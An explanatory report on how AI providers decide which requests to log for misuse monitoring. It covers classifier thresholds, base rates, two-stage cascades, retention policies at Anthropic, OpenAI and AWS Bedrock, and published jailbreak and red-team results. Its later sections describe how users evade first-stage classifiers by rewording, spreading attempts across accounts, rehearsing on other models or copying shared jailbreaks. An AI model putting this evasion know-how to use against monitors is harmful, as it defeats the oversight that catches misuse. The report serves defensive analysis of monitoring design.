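# Selective and blanket logging in the monitoring of AI misuse

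## What do AI providers record, and what are the choices?

Misuse monitoring is an AI provider's effort to detect and investigate harmful use of a model, such as fraud, computer break-ins or attempts to develop biological weapons. The provider is the company that runs the model for customers, often the model's developer but sometimes a cloud company that rents out other developers' models. The basic unit of monitoring is the request, which is one prompt together with the model's answer. A large provider handles far more requests than people could read, so software scans them first, and the provider has to decide which ones to keep.

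A provider that uses selective logging stores only the requests that an automatic classifier has marked as suspicious. A provider that uses blanket logging stores every request for a fixed time, called the retention window, which is commonly 30 days. The stored requests make up the log, which usually also includes details such as the account, the time and the classifier's score.

### The path of one request

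Suppose a customer asks a model for a script that tries a list of passwords against a login page. The customer could be a security tester with the owner's permission or a thief. A first-stage classifier scores the request. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes these classifiers as versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training. Several can run at once, each watching for one kind of harm. Together they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using much computing power or getting in the way of harmless use. Slower, more careful checks come later because running them on everything would take too much computing power.

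The classifier flags requests that score above a threshold set by the provider. Lowering the threshold raises both the classifier's recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. If the password script scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the classifier does not flag it.

The model then writes the script, and the customer receives it. If the score had been higher, the provider could have intervened at this point. When a classifier suggests that a user may want spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads alongside the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether.

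The provider stores or discards the request only at this point. Stored requests can go through offline analysis, in which software studies them after the model has answered, often many at once. One of Anthropic's methods is hierarchical summarization. Software summarizes each interaction, then examines the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account, such as an automated influence operation whose separate messages look innocent. The company's investigators also compare an account's activity with typical usage and check internal records against outside reports of attacks. If something looks serious enough, a person may read the request.

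Finally, the provider deletes the data, though not necessarily all at once. If a commercial customer's chat is flagged for breaking the usage policy, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows the company to keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. For five years, then, the company may still know that a chat set off a classifier but no longer be able to read it.

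A log cannot stop the first harmful answer, because the request is stored only after the customer has received the answer. It can help afterward. The provider can find misuse that the first-stage classifier missed and ban the account before the customer makes another request. Investigators can work out what else the person did and who may have been harmed, and engineers can use the confirmed cases to build better classifiers. Logs are most useful against misuse that goes on for days or weeks. If a single answer does all the damage, a log can help explain what happened and perhaps prevent a repeat, but only the real-time classifier or the model's own refusal could have stopped that answer.

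### Scanning, storing and reading

An AI provider makes three separate decisions: which requests the software scans, which requests the provider stores, and who may read the stored ones.

Selective and blanket logging both scan every request but differ in which requests they keep. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for request x, t the threshold and W the retention window. A blanket log holds every request younger than W, while a selective log holds only those for which s(x) > t. With the same window, the selective log is part of the blanket log, so the choice between them is only about whether to keep the requests that the classifier let pass, which include the password script.

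Scanning continues even when a provider does not store prompts and answers. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, apart from narrow exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets the rules for the company's most capable models, the ZDR option for those models affects only the retention and review of stored data, and real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic. More generally, Anthropic keeps the classifier results of its ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy.

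Zero data retention (ZDR) also has exceptions, which vary by provider. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes one for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting because the law requires it to report such material. Anthropic's exception is much wider. Its *API and data retention* allows the company to keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the chat, whatever arrangement the customer has. ZDR with this exception is, in effect, close to selective logging.

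Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, for models under the company's 30-day storage rule, no employee can read stored conversations by default. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read them, through a controlled process that a flag can trigger, and a tamper-proof record captures each access. A blanket log can therefore be read mostly by software and only rarely by people.

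The three jobs can be split between different parties. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a scheme in which the customer stores the log, automated systems scan it, and the customer's own staff follow up the flags. The scheme reached public beta in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that the stored conversations are not used to train classifiers. The scheme therefore gives up one use of a log in exchange for privacy.

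### Four policies and what each leaves behind

If the customer in the password script example was a thief, a company might discover a break-in three weeks later, find a copy of the script on one of its servers, and send it to the provider. How much the provider can then learn depends on what it chose to record before anyone knew there was a case.

With zero retention, the provider has no text to search. If it kept classifier results, it could check whether a particular account had ever been flagged. But it cannot trace the script to the account, and in this case the script did not trigger a flag.

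With selective logging, the provider can search the flagged requests. This is useful if the thief also asked for something more blatant. If the search finds nothing, the provider cannot tell whether the thief never used this model or the classifier missed the request. Reviewers can read the flagged requests to work out the classifier's precision, the share of them that are truly harmful. They cannot calculate recall from the log, because it does not contain the harmful requests that the classifier missed.

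With blanket logging and a 30-day window, the script is still in storage on day 21. The provider can run a retrospective search, which means searching old requests for a sign that became known only later. Once investigators find the account, they can read its earlier and later requests, if the access rules allow it. Engineers can also run an improved classifier over the whole month of traffic. But if the company had taken six weeks to notice the break-in, the provider would already have deleted the script, and the blanket log would have been no more useful for this request than a selective one.

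A fourth policy is to keep a random sample, say one request in 100, whatever the classifier's score. This is a poor way to investigate a particular break-in, because the chance that the sample includes the script itself is 1 percent. If the thief made 200 requests, the chance that at least one is kept is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent, but on average only two would be kept, and they may not reveal much. However, because selection does not depend on the classifier, reviewers can use the sample to estimate the base rate (the share of all requests that are truly harmful) and the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed. A provider can also combine policies, for example by keeping all flagged requests plus a small sample of the rest.

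### Amazon Bedrock as a concrete case

Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets customers use models from several developers. It runs three of the four policies at the same time. The table is based on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as worded in early November 2026, and *Data retention*, AWS's companion guide to customer settings.

| Models on Bedrock | What AWS stores to detect misuse | Retention window | Human review |
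|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, except four open-weight ones | Flagged requests only | Up to 30 days | Not required |
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | All requests | Up to 30 days | By AWS, for flagged requests |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | None | None |

There are exceptions in both directions. Eligible customers can ask for ZDR on the OpenAI models, and some Claude customers have it on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the end of 2026. However, AWS may store and review any image that its software identifies as apparent child sexual abuse material. Claude Fable 5.2 is missing from the AWS list because it came out a few days later, on November 9, but Anthropic applies the same 30-day rule to it on every platform, including Bedrock. Anthropic requires storage for at least 30 days and AWS promises to store for no more than 30, so AWS can meet both terms only by keeping the requests for exactly 30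 days.

Customers use a setting with ordered levels to limit the storage and review they will accept. Choosing "none" rules out all storage, and AWS then blocks any request to Fable 5 and returns an error. To use Fable 5, the customer has to raise the setting to "aws_review", which permits both storage and human review. Raising it does not cause AWS to start storing requests to Opus 4.8, because each model has its own rule and the setting only limits what AWS may do.

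AWS's two documents do not quite agree on which requests AWS may review. Under the abuse-detection rules, only flagged traffic is open to potential human review, but the guide to the settings states that AWS may review Fable 5 data "on any request". The first probably describes what AWS does and the second what the customer permits, but a customer with confidential material would want to know which one is binding. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to agree to a setting that let it share their stored data with Anthropic. AWS now reviews the data itself and passes none of it to Anthropic. It still stores every request for 30 days.

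The logging policy depends on the platform as well as the model. By default, logging is broader on OpenAI's own API than on Bedrock. OpenAI's *Your data* describes abuse-monitoring logs that cover all use of the API, can include prompts and responses, and last up to 30 days unless the customer has approval for an exemption. A business that moves the same work from OpenAI to Bedrock can therefore go from something like blanket logging to selective logging without changing the model.

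The first two rows of the table are close to a controlled comparison, because they share a cloud company, a maximum window and a stated purpose ("automated offline abuse detection") and differ mainly in whether unflagged requests are kept. For Fable 5, offline analysis can re-examine requests that the first-stage classifier passed. For the OpenAI models, it can filter out false alarms and connect flagged requests with each other, but it never receives a harmful request that the classifier scored too low.

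## How do base rates shape a log of flagged traffic?

The base rate of harmful requests and the classifier's recall and false-positive rate determine the precision of a log of flagged requests, which is the share of those requests that are harmful. When harmful requests are rare, precision is very low even for a good classifier.

### Bayes' rule for flags

Multiply the base rate by the recall, and the result is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged. Multiply the harmless share by the false-positive rate, and the result is the share that is harmless but flagged anyway. Precision is the first product divided by the sum of the two. Writing b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

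precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given harm into the chance of harm given a flag.

In an invented example, a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its first-stage classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The selective log therefore stores an average of 9.5 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones a day, so roughly one stored request in 10,500 is harmful. The provider discards the other 99.9 million requests, including an average of one harmful request every two days. Over 30 days, the selective log accumulates 285 harmful requests among 3 million harmless ones. A blanket log would also contain the 15 harmful requests that the classifier missed, but it would hold 3 billion requests in total.

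The classifier in this example is decent. A flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by R/F, which is 950 here. But the odds started at about one in 10 million, so a flag raises them only to about one in 10,500.

Recall has almost no effect on the size of the log. If it fell from 95% to 10%, perhaps because users had learned to word their requests differently, the log would grow by about 100,001 requests a day instead of 100,010. Someone who monitored only the number of flags would not notice that the classifier had begun to miss most misuse.

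Suppose the provider also counts ordinary fraud as harmful, and the number of harmful requests rises from 10 to 10,000 a day. Precision rises to about 9%, which makes the log much easier to review, but the provider now discards 500 harmful requests a day. The share lost is still 5%, but whether that loss is tolerable depends on the kind of harm and how much of it there is.

False positives also add up across classifiers. A provider that runs ten of them, each for a different harm and each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, could store close to 1% of its harmless traffic.

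### An alarm and a log

The argument about rare events came into computer security through work on intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users and a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector never misses an intrusion.

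Axelsson's installation had one security officer, who probably had other duties. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. So the false-alarm rate was the main limit on a detector's usefulness, and Axelsson argued for judging it against the number of intrusions expected. By that standard, several detectors with published results had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

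The hypothetical AI provider is worse off because its base rate is 200 times lower than that of Axelsson's office network. The false-positive rate that gave the network 66% precision would give the provider less than 1%. For half its flags to be correct, the provider would need a false-positive rate below one in 10 million.

Such low precision would be unworkable if a person had to respond to every flag, but it is workable in a log because stored requests can be reviewed later. Software can sort the day's 100,000 flags, group them by account and pass a few dozen to reviewers. The selective log contains about 10,500 requests for each harmful one, compared with 10 million in the full traffic.

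### Two thresholds

A provider can use one classifier score to decide both whether to block a request and whether to store it, with a different threshold for each. The password script in the earlier example scored 0.4. If the provider blocked requests above 0.5 but stored those above 0.1, the customer would still get the script, but the provider would have a copy when the hacked company called three weeks later.

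The threshold for storing a request can be lower than the threshold for blocking it, because wrongly storing a harmless request does less harm than wrongly blocking one. Let p be the probability that a request with a given score is harmful. Blocking is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)D, where H is the harm that a correct block prevents and D is the harm of turning away a harmless user. Storing is worthwhile when pV > (1 − p)c, where V is the value of having a harmful request on file and c is the burden, in storage and privacy, of keeping a harmless one. V is smaller than H, since logging a request does not undo the answer already given. If V is a tenth of H and c is a thousandth of D, then for rare harms the provider should start storing at about one hundredth of the probability at which it starts blocking.

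Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of how large D can be. The company deliberately set the model's classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably harmless, a policy it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that at launch the model blocked almost all biology questions and handed them to a less capable model. This affected clinicians and people asking about lab results or symptoms. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its tests, but professional biology research remained blocked. The Hacker News (2026) reported that handovers of all kinds affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. Still, a provider would need a strong reason to annoy that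 many customers. If Anthropic had only stored those requests, the customers would have received their answers but lost some privacy.

If the hypothetical provider lowers its threshold for storing requests until recall reaches 99% and the false-positive rate reaches 1%, the log grows tenfold and missed cases of misuse fall from 0.5 to 0.1 a day. Blocking at the same threshold would refuse a million harmless requests a day.

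| What the provider stores | Harmless requests stored per day | Harmful requests stored per day | Harmful requests discarded per day | Extra harmless requests stored for each extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, strict threshold | 100,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10,500 |
| Flagged, loose threshold | 1 million | 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.25 million |
| Everything | 100 million | 10 | 0 | 990 million |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with storing nothing. Each step toward a complete log requires storing far more traffic per additional harmful request than the previous step did. With these numbers, loosening the threshold captures four fifths of the harmful requests that the strict log missed, while storing 1% of the traffic. The remaining reasons for blanket logging would be to capture the last 0.1 harmful requests a day, or doubt that recall is really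 99%. The second reason is more serious, because the 99% is an assumption about requests that nobody has looked at.

A provider can also vary the threshold by account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary, and more context for monitors, for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. This is attractive because, by Bayes' rule, a flag is more likely to be correct when harmful requests are more common. If one request in 1,000 from such accounts is harmful, the classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 49%, compared with one in 10,500 on general traffic.

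### Cascades and the first-stage cap

A two-stage cascade is a standard way for providers to get high recall without refusing too many people. A classifier that uses little compute scores every request and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to refuse them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to guard against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because a first-stage flag only sends the request to the second classifier, the first stage can have a much lower threshold for flagging. On real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the first stage of the finished system escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times the 0.05% that the system as a whole marked for refusal.

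A cascade's recall is R₁ × R₂, where R₁ is the first stage's recall and R₂ is the share of harmful requests reaching the second stage that the second stage catches. R₂ cannot exceed 1, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed R₁. False-positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the reason to build a cascade.

The loose threshold from the example, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, can serve as the first of two stages. If the second stage catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 10,000 harmless and 9.4 harmful requests out of the million it receives each day. The first stage misses 0.1 harmful requests a day and the second misses 0.5.

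These two losses differ in whether they can be recovered later. If the provider stores everything that the first stage escalates, the 0.5 requests lost at the second stage are still on file, and a better classifier or a suspicious investigator can find them. If it stores only what both stages flag, those requests are gone. Two providers with identical cascades could therefore both say they keep "flagged requests" and have logs that differ a hundredfold in size.

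Selective logging followed by offline analysis is a cascade, so the offline software can find misuse only in traffic that the first-stage classifier flagged. Blanket logging removes this limit only if the second stage also examines unflagged traffic. A provider that stores everything but starts every analysis from the flags pays for the extra storage without improving recall, at least until someone has a reason to search the rest.

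Harmful requests are hard to find in the remaining traffic because they are so rare. The 99.9 million requests a day that the strict classifier does not flag contain an average of 0.5 harmful ones, or one in 200 million. If the more compute-intensive classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1% on this traffic, running it over all of these requests would produce about 100,000 new flags a day and find at most one harmful request every two days. To make this worthwhile, the provider needs a much lower false-positive rate or a narrower search, such as one for stored requests that contain a particular script.

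Sending all traffic to the second-stage classifier would also greatly increase computing costs. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, the second stage cost about three times as much per request as the first and received roughly 10% of traffic. The average request therefore cost about 1.3 times as much as the first stage alone, compared with 4 times if every request had gone through both. In the finished system, the first stage is almost free, so nearly all the cost comes from the 5.5% of traffic that goes further. Sending all of it to the second stage would multiply the total cost by about 18. Offline processing can be cheaper because no customer is waiting for an answer, but it would still incur the expense that the cascade was designed to avoid.

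### Error rates of production classifiers

Most of the published figures are about blocking, and very few measure recall on real traffic, but we can use them to check whether the invented 95% and 0.1% are plausible.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's approach, which uses one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model produces them. Both are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In an automated test on chemical weapons, using jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) of kinds held out from training, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model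 by 23.7%.

Because requests for help with such weapons are so rare, nearly all the added refusals must have been mistakes, so 0.38% is close to a false-positive rate. It would mean 380,000 wrongful refusals a day on the invented provider's traffic. The 95% figure is harder to apply to that traffic because it includes attempts that the model would have refused on its own, and because the test attacks may not resemble what real attackers send.

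The 2026 successor replaced the separate prompt and answer checks with a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. The final version adds a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They hired people to find a single jailbreak strategy that would work on eight questions about weapons, and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

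| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The firmest result is that probes can now score every request with very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

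The improvement in refusals is smaller than the headline comparison with the 2025 paper's 0.38% suggests. Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older design already refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade before it. The evidence that the final system is more robust than that cascade is also weak. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have been expected to find 1.7, so finding one is very weak evidence of improvement. Nobody in the paid program found a strategy that worked on all eight questions for either cascade, though expert testers outside the program broke the earlier one with substantial effort and automated tools.

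These vulnerability rates are not miss rates, because most attempts in such a contest fail for other reasons. A separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers comes closer to measuring a miss rate. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. The invented classifier is therefore plausible for weapons questions, and may be a little pessimistic.

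It is optimistic for hacking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers for Google DeepMind on separate sets of harmless and harmful prompts. The percentages below are rounded.

| Classifier | Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short direct attacks missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed |
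|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 14% | 8.6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16% | 34% |

The second column matters to anyone who works in security, because harmless questions that resemble attacks were flagged at roughly ten to fifty times the ordinary rate. A selective log will therefore contain a disproportionate share of requests from security testers, teachers and students. Loosening the threshold would probably add more of these people's requests before it added other people's.

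Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds behind the probe's figures by giving errors on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, since they wanted a system that could intervene without bothering ordinary users. A provider choosing what to store could reasonably accept more false flags for better recall. The team also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decided only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

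OpenAI published figures for both stages of a cascade in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks. The first stage detects only whether a conversation is about biology. On test data meant to resemble production traffic, it had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. The second stage is a reasoning model that detects dangerous biological help, and on deliberately difficult cases it had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%. Multiplying the two recalls would not give a reliable recall for the whole cascade, because the test sets were different and a conversation about making a pathogen is probably easier to recognize as biology than a borderline one about diet.

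A published precision, such as the 65%, cannot be carried over to live traffic because precision changes with the base rate, even when the classifier behaves in exactly the same way. If half the test cases were dangerous, a precision of 65% would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless cases. With one dangerous case in 1,000, the same classifier would have a precision of about 0.2%. Recall and the false-positive rate can also change from one kind of traffic to another.

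Newer models have come with fewer figures of this kind. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its classifiers are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade them. When an automated attacker had 400 turns and could rewind after each block, it succeeded 5.4% of the time, on tasks that Anthropic described as mostly simple. The same attack succeeded 56.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8.

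## What happens when users try to evade the first classifier?

If a user rewords a harmful request until the first-stage classifier gives it a low score, a provider that logs selectively will answer the request and then discard it. The main objection to selective logging is that the same classifier is used to block requests and to select which ones to keep, so a single error lets a harmful request through and leaves no record of it.

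The problem is worst when a provider blocks and stores at the same threshold. Its log then contains the harmful requests it refused but none of the harmful answers that reached customers. A lower threshold for storage helps only if the reworded request still scores above it. If the thief finds wording that cuts the password script's score from 0.4 to 0.05, it probably falls below both thresholds.

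### Independent and shared errors

Suppose users learn to evade the invented provider's classifier, and its recall falls from 95% to 20%. The selective log now captures only 2 of the 10 harmful requests a day. Over 30 days it loses 240, up from 15. A blanket log still contains all 300, but 240 of them are unflagged, so someone has to search for them.

Suppose that a separate system decides what to store, and that it also misses 5% of harmful requests. If the two systems' errors are independent, a harmful request gets past both with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That happens about once every 40 days, compared with once every two days when one classifier decides both what to block and what to store. If users then learn to evade only the blocking classifier, the provider answers 8 harmful requests a day but loses the record of only 0.4 of them.

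Two real classifiers are unlikely to be fully independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the classifiers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When ρ, the correlation between the two classifiers' misses, is 0, the misses are independent. When ρ is 1 and the miss rates are equal, both classifiers miss the same requests, so the second adds nothing. If each misses 5% of harmful requests and ρ is 0.5, about 2.6% of harmful requests get past both, roughly ten times the 0.25% that would if the misses were independent.

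*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that reducing the correlation between two models' errors does not necessarily reduce the number of errors they share, because that number also depends on how often each model is wrong. If two classifiers each miss 80% of evasive requests, they will both miss 64% of them even if their errors are uncorrelated.

### Failed attempts leave flags

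Defenders of selective logging can reply that evasion usually takes many tries. If each try has a 30% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten tries is flagged is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Anthropic cites attacks that involve hundreds of attempts as a reason for keeping all requests to its most capable models for 30 days, but those attacks are also the most likely to leave at least one request in a selective log.

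Tests of deployed safeguards support this reply. The one high-risk vulnerability that Cunningham and colleagues reported in their final system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the program's average pace. Even if the classifier had flagged only 1% of them, the log would contain about 34 flags.

Long tasks also give the classifier many chances to flag misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions in a test of building software exploits, after an average of 27 turns. If the chance of a flag were the same at every turn, that average would imply about 3.7% per turn, and ten turns would produce a flag only 31% of the time. The chance probably isn't constant, because early turns may look like ordinary programming. The test also did not involve users trying to hide what they were doing. A log that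 keeps only the flagged requests may still show earlier turns, since an agent's prompt often includes much of the session so far.

The reply is weak because the flagged tries are the ones that failed. In the ten-try example, three tries enter the log on average. If the tenth try worked, the log shows an account that asked for something harmful a few times and then stopped. An investigator cannot tell whether the person gave up or succeeded, and cannot read any answer the model gave. The provider keeps the successful request only if an earlier flag causes it to store the account's other traffic.

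This works only if a failed attempt is flagged before the user succeeds. Nine failed attempts produce at least one flag 96% of the time, but two do so only 51% of the time, and a user who succeeds on the first attempt produces no flags.

A single flag is also common among innocent users. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 5,000 harmless requests has a 99% chance of at least one flag if the errors are independent. At the 6.7% rate that Kramár and colleagues measured on harmless security questions, a teacher who asked ten of them would have a 50% chance of at least one flag. The provider therefore needs to look for a pattern, such as three flags in ten requests, and even that would catch some innocent people.

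### When the probability formula fails

The 97% figure assumes that one person makes every try on one account with one provider, and that each try has the same independent chance of being flagged. The table shows what happens without those assumptions. In each row, a user fails nine times and then succeeds on the tenth try, which is not flagged.

| How the nine failures happen | Chance that this provider has any flag from them | Chance that the successful account has an earlier flag |
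|---|---|---|
| On the same account, each with an independent 30% chance of a flag | 96% | 96% |
| On nine other accounts, one try each | 96% | 0% |
| On another company's model | 0% | 0% |
| On the same account, where the classifier flags 60% of failures by half of such users and none by the other half | 50% | 50% |

When a user spreads attempts across accounts, the flags do not lead the provider to the request that matters. The provider has about three accounts with one flag each, among roughly 100,000 harmless requests flagged each day. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic says that the most sophisticated misuse spreads across many tasks, sessions and accounts.

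An attacker who rehearses on another model leaves the provider no record of failed attempts, but rehearsal helps only if the resulting attack also works on the provider's system. The evidence suggests that attacks often don't transfer easily. Alotaibi and Ahmed developed 100 attack prompts against an unprotected model and then tried them on a guard model, a separate AI model trained to recognize harmful text. One got through, compared with three of 100 prompts developed against the guard itself. According to Anthropic's system card, the outside testing company Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt a strategy from an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards to the launch version. Rehearsal therefore spares an attacker some failures that the provider could see, but a careful attacker would probably still have to make some attempts against the real target.

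The last row of the table has the same average flag rate as the first, 30%, but half the users never set off the classifier. Tries beyond the tenth barely raise the share of users flagged, because by then nearly all the careless users have been flagged, and the skilled ones never will be. The outcome of a user's try can also depend on earlier ones, because someone who has found wording that evades the classifier can reuse it. The chance of a flag then falls sharply after the first success.

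Other people can also copy a working technique. The person who discovered it may have triggered dozens of flags through failed attempts, but people who copy it skip those attempts. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that includes "discoverability", meaning how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A widely shared jailbreak is about the worst case for selective logging, at least until the provider learns of it and retrains the classifier.

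### How hard are deployed safeguards to evade?

In most public tests, testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Finding one is much harder than evading a classifier once, which is enough to keep a request out of a selective log. Like the vulnerability rates in the previous section, the results show how much effort an attacker needs, not the classifier's recall.

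In the first bug bounty for Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to find a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. Nobody succeeded in thousands of hours of testing. This showed that strong protection was possible, but not that it was usable, because the prototype classifiers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

The tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in 2026 are more relevant because those safeguards went into service. By June 5, a public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to around 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on single, simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The participants could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block. Those in the public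 bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5 itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further with Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. AISI described these as interim results from a short testing period.

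The early result matters more for logging than the later one. Anthropic aims its classifiers mainly at long tasks by agents because it considers these the route to widespread abuse, and its safeguards seem to work best on those tasks. A request for one useful piece of code is easier to get through, and if the first classifier misses it, a selective log keeps no record of it.

Results for OpenAI's models are similarly mixed. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's system card in reporting that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to launch.

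Yet an independent test that July found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in that family. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the test, in which an automated toolkit ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

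| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The difference between the AISI and FAR.AI results probably comes from access and skill. FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques, and the organization warns that an expert could do much better. Government testers can also get help from the developer. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards earlier, the company gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some enforcement. An ordinary attacker gets none of this help and may lose the account after a few failures, so what took AISI six hours could take someone else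 much longer.

Safeguards have improved, but the UK government's December 2025 summary of two years of AISI testing reported that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. UKTN (2025) reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher attributed such gains to targeted investment, including separate classifiers, and said that robustness varied a lot by domain and provider.

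The models themselves have also become more likely to refuse jailbreak attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But repeated attempts help attackers as well as investigators. If attempts were independent and there were no further safeguards, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. OpenAI's system card for Astra therefore includes a stricter test, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

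### Would a second classifier catch what the first missed?

In the evasion example, a month's blanket log contains 240 unflagged harmful requests. A second classifier would find 228 of them if the evasion doesn't affect its 5% miss rate, but only 48 if it misses 80% of what the first one missed. Either way, it adds about 3 million false flags at a rate of 0.1%, so its value depends heavily on how much the two classifiers' errors overlap.

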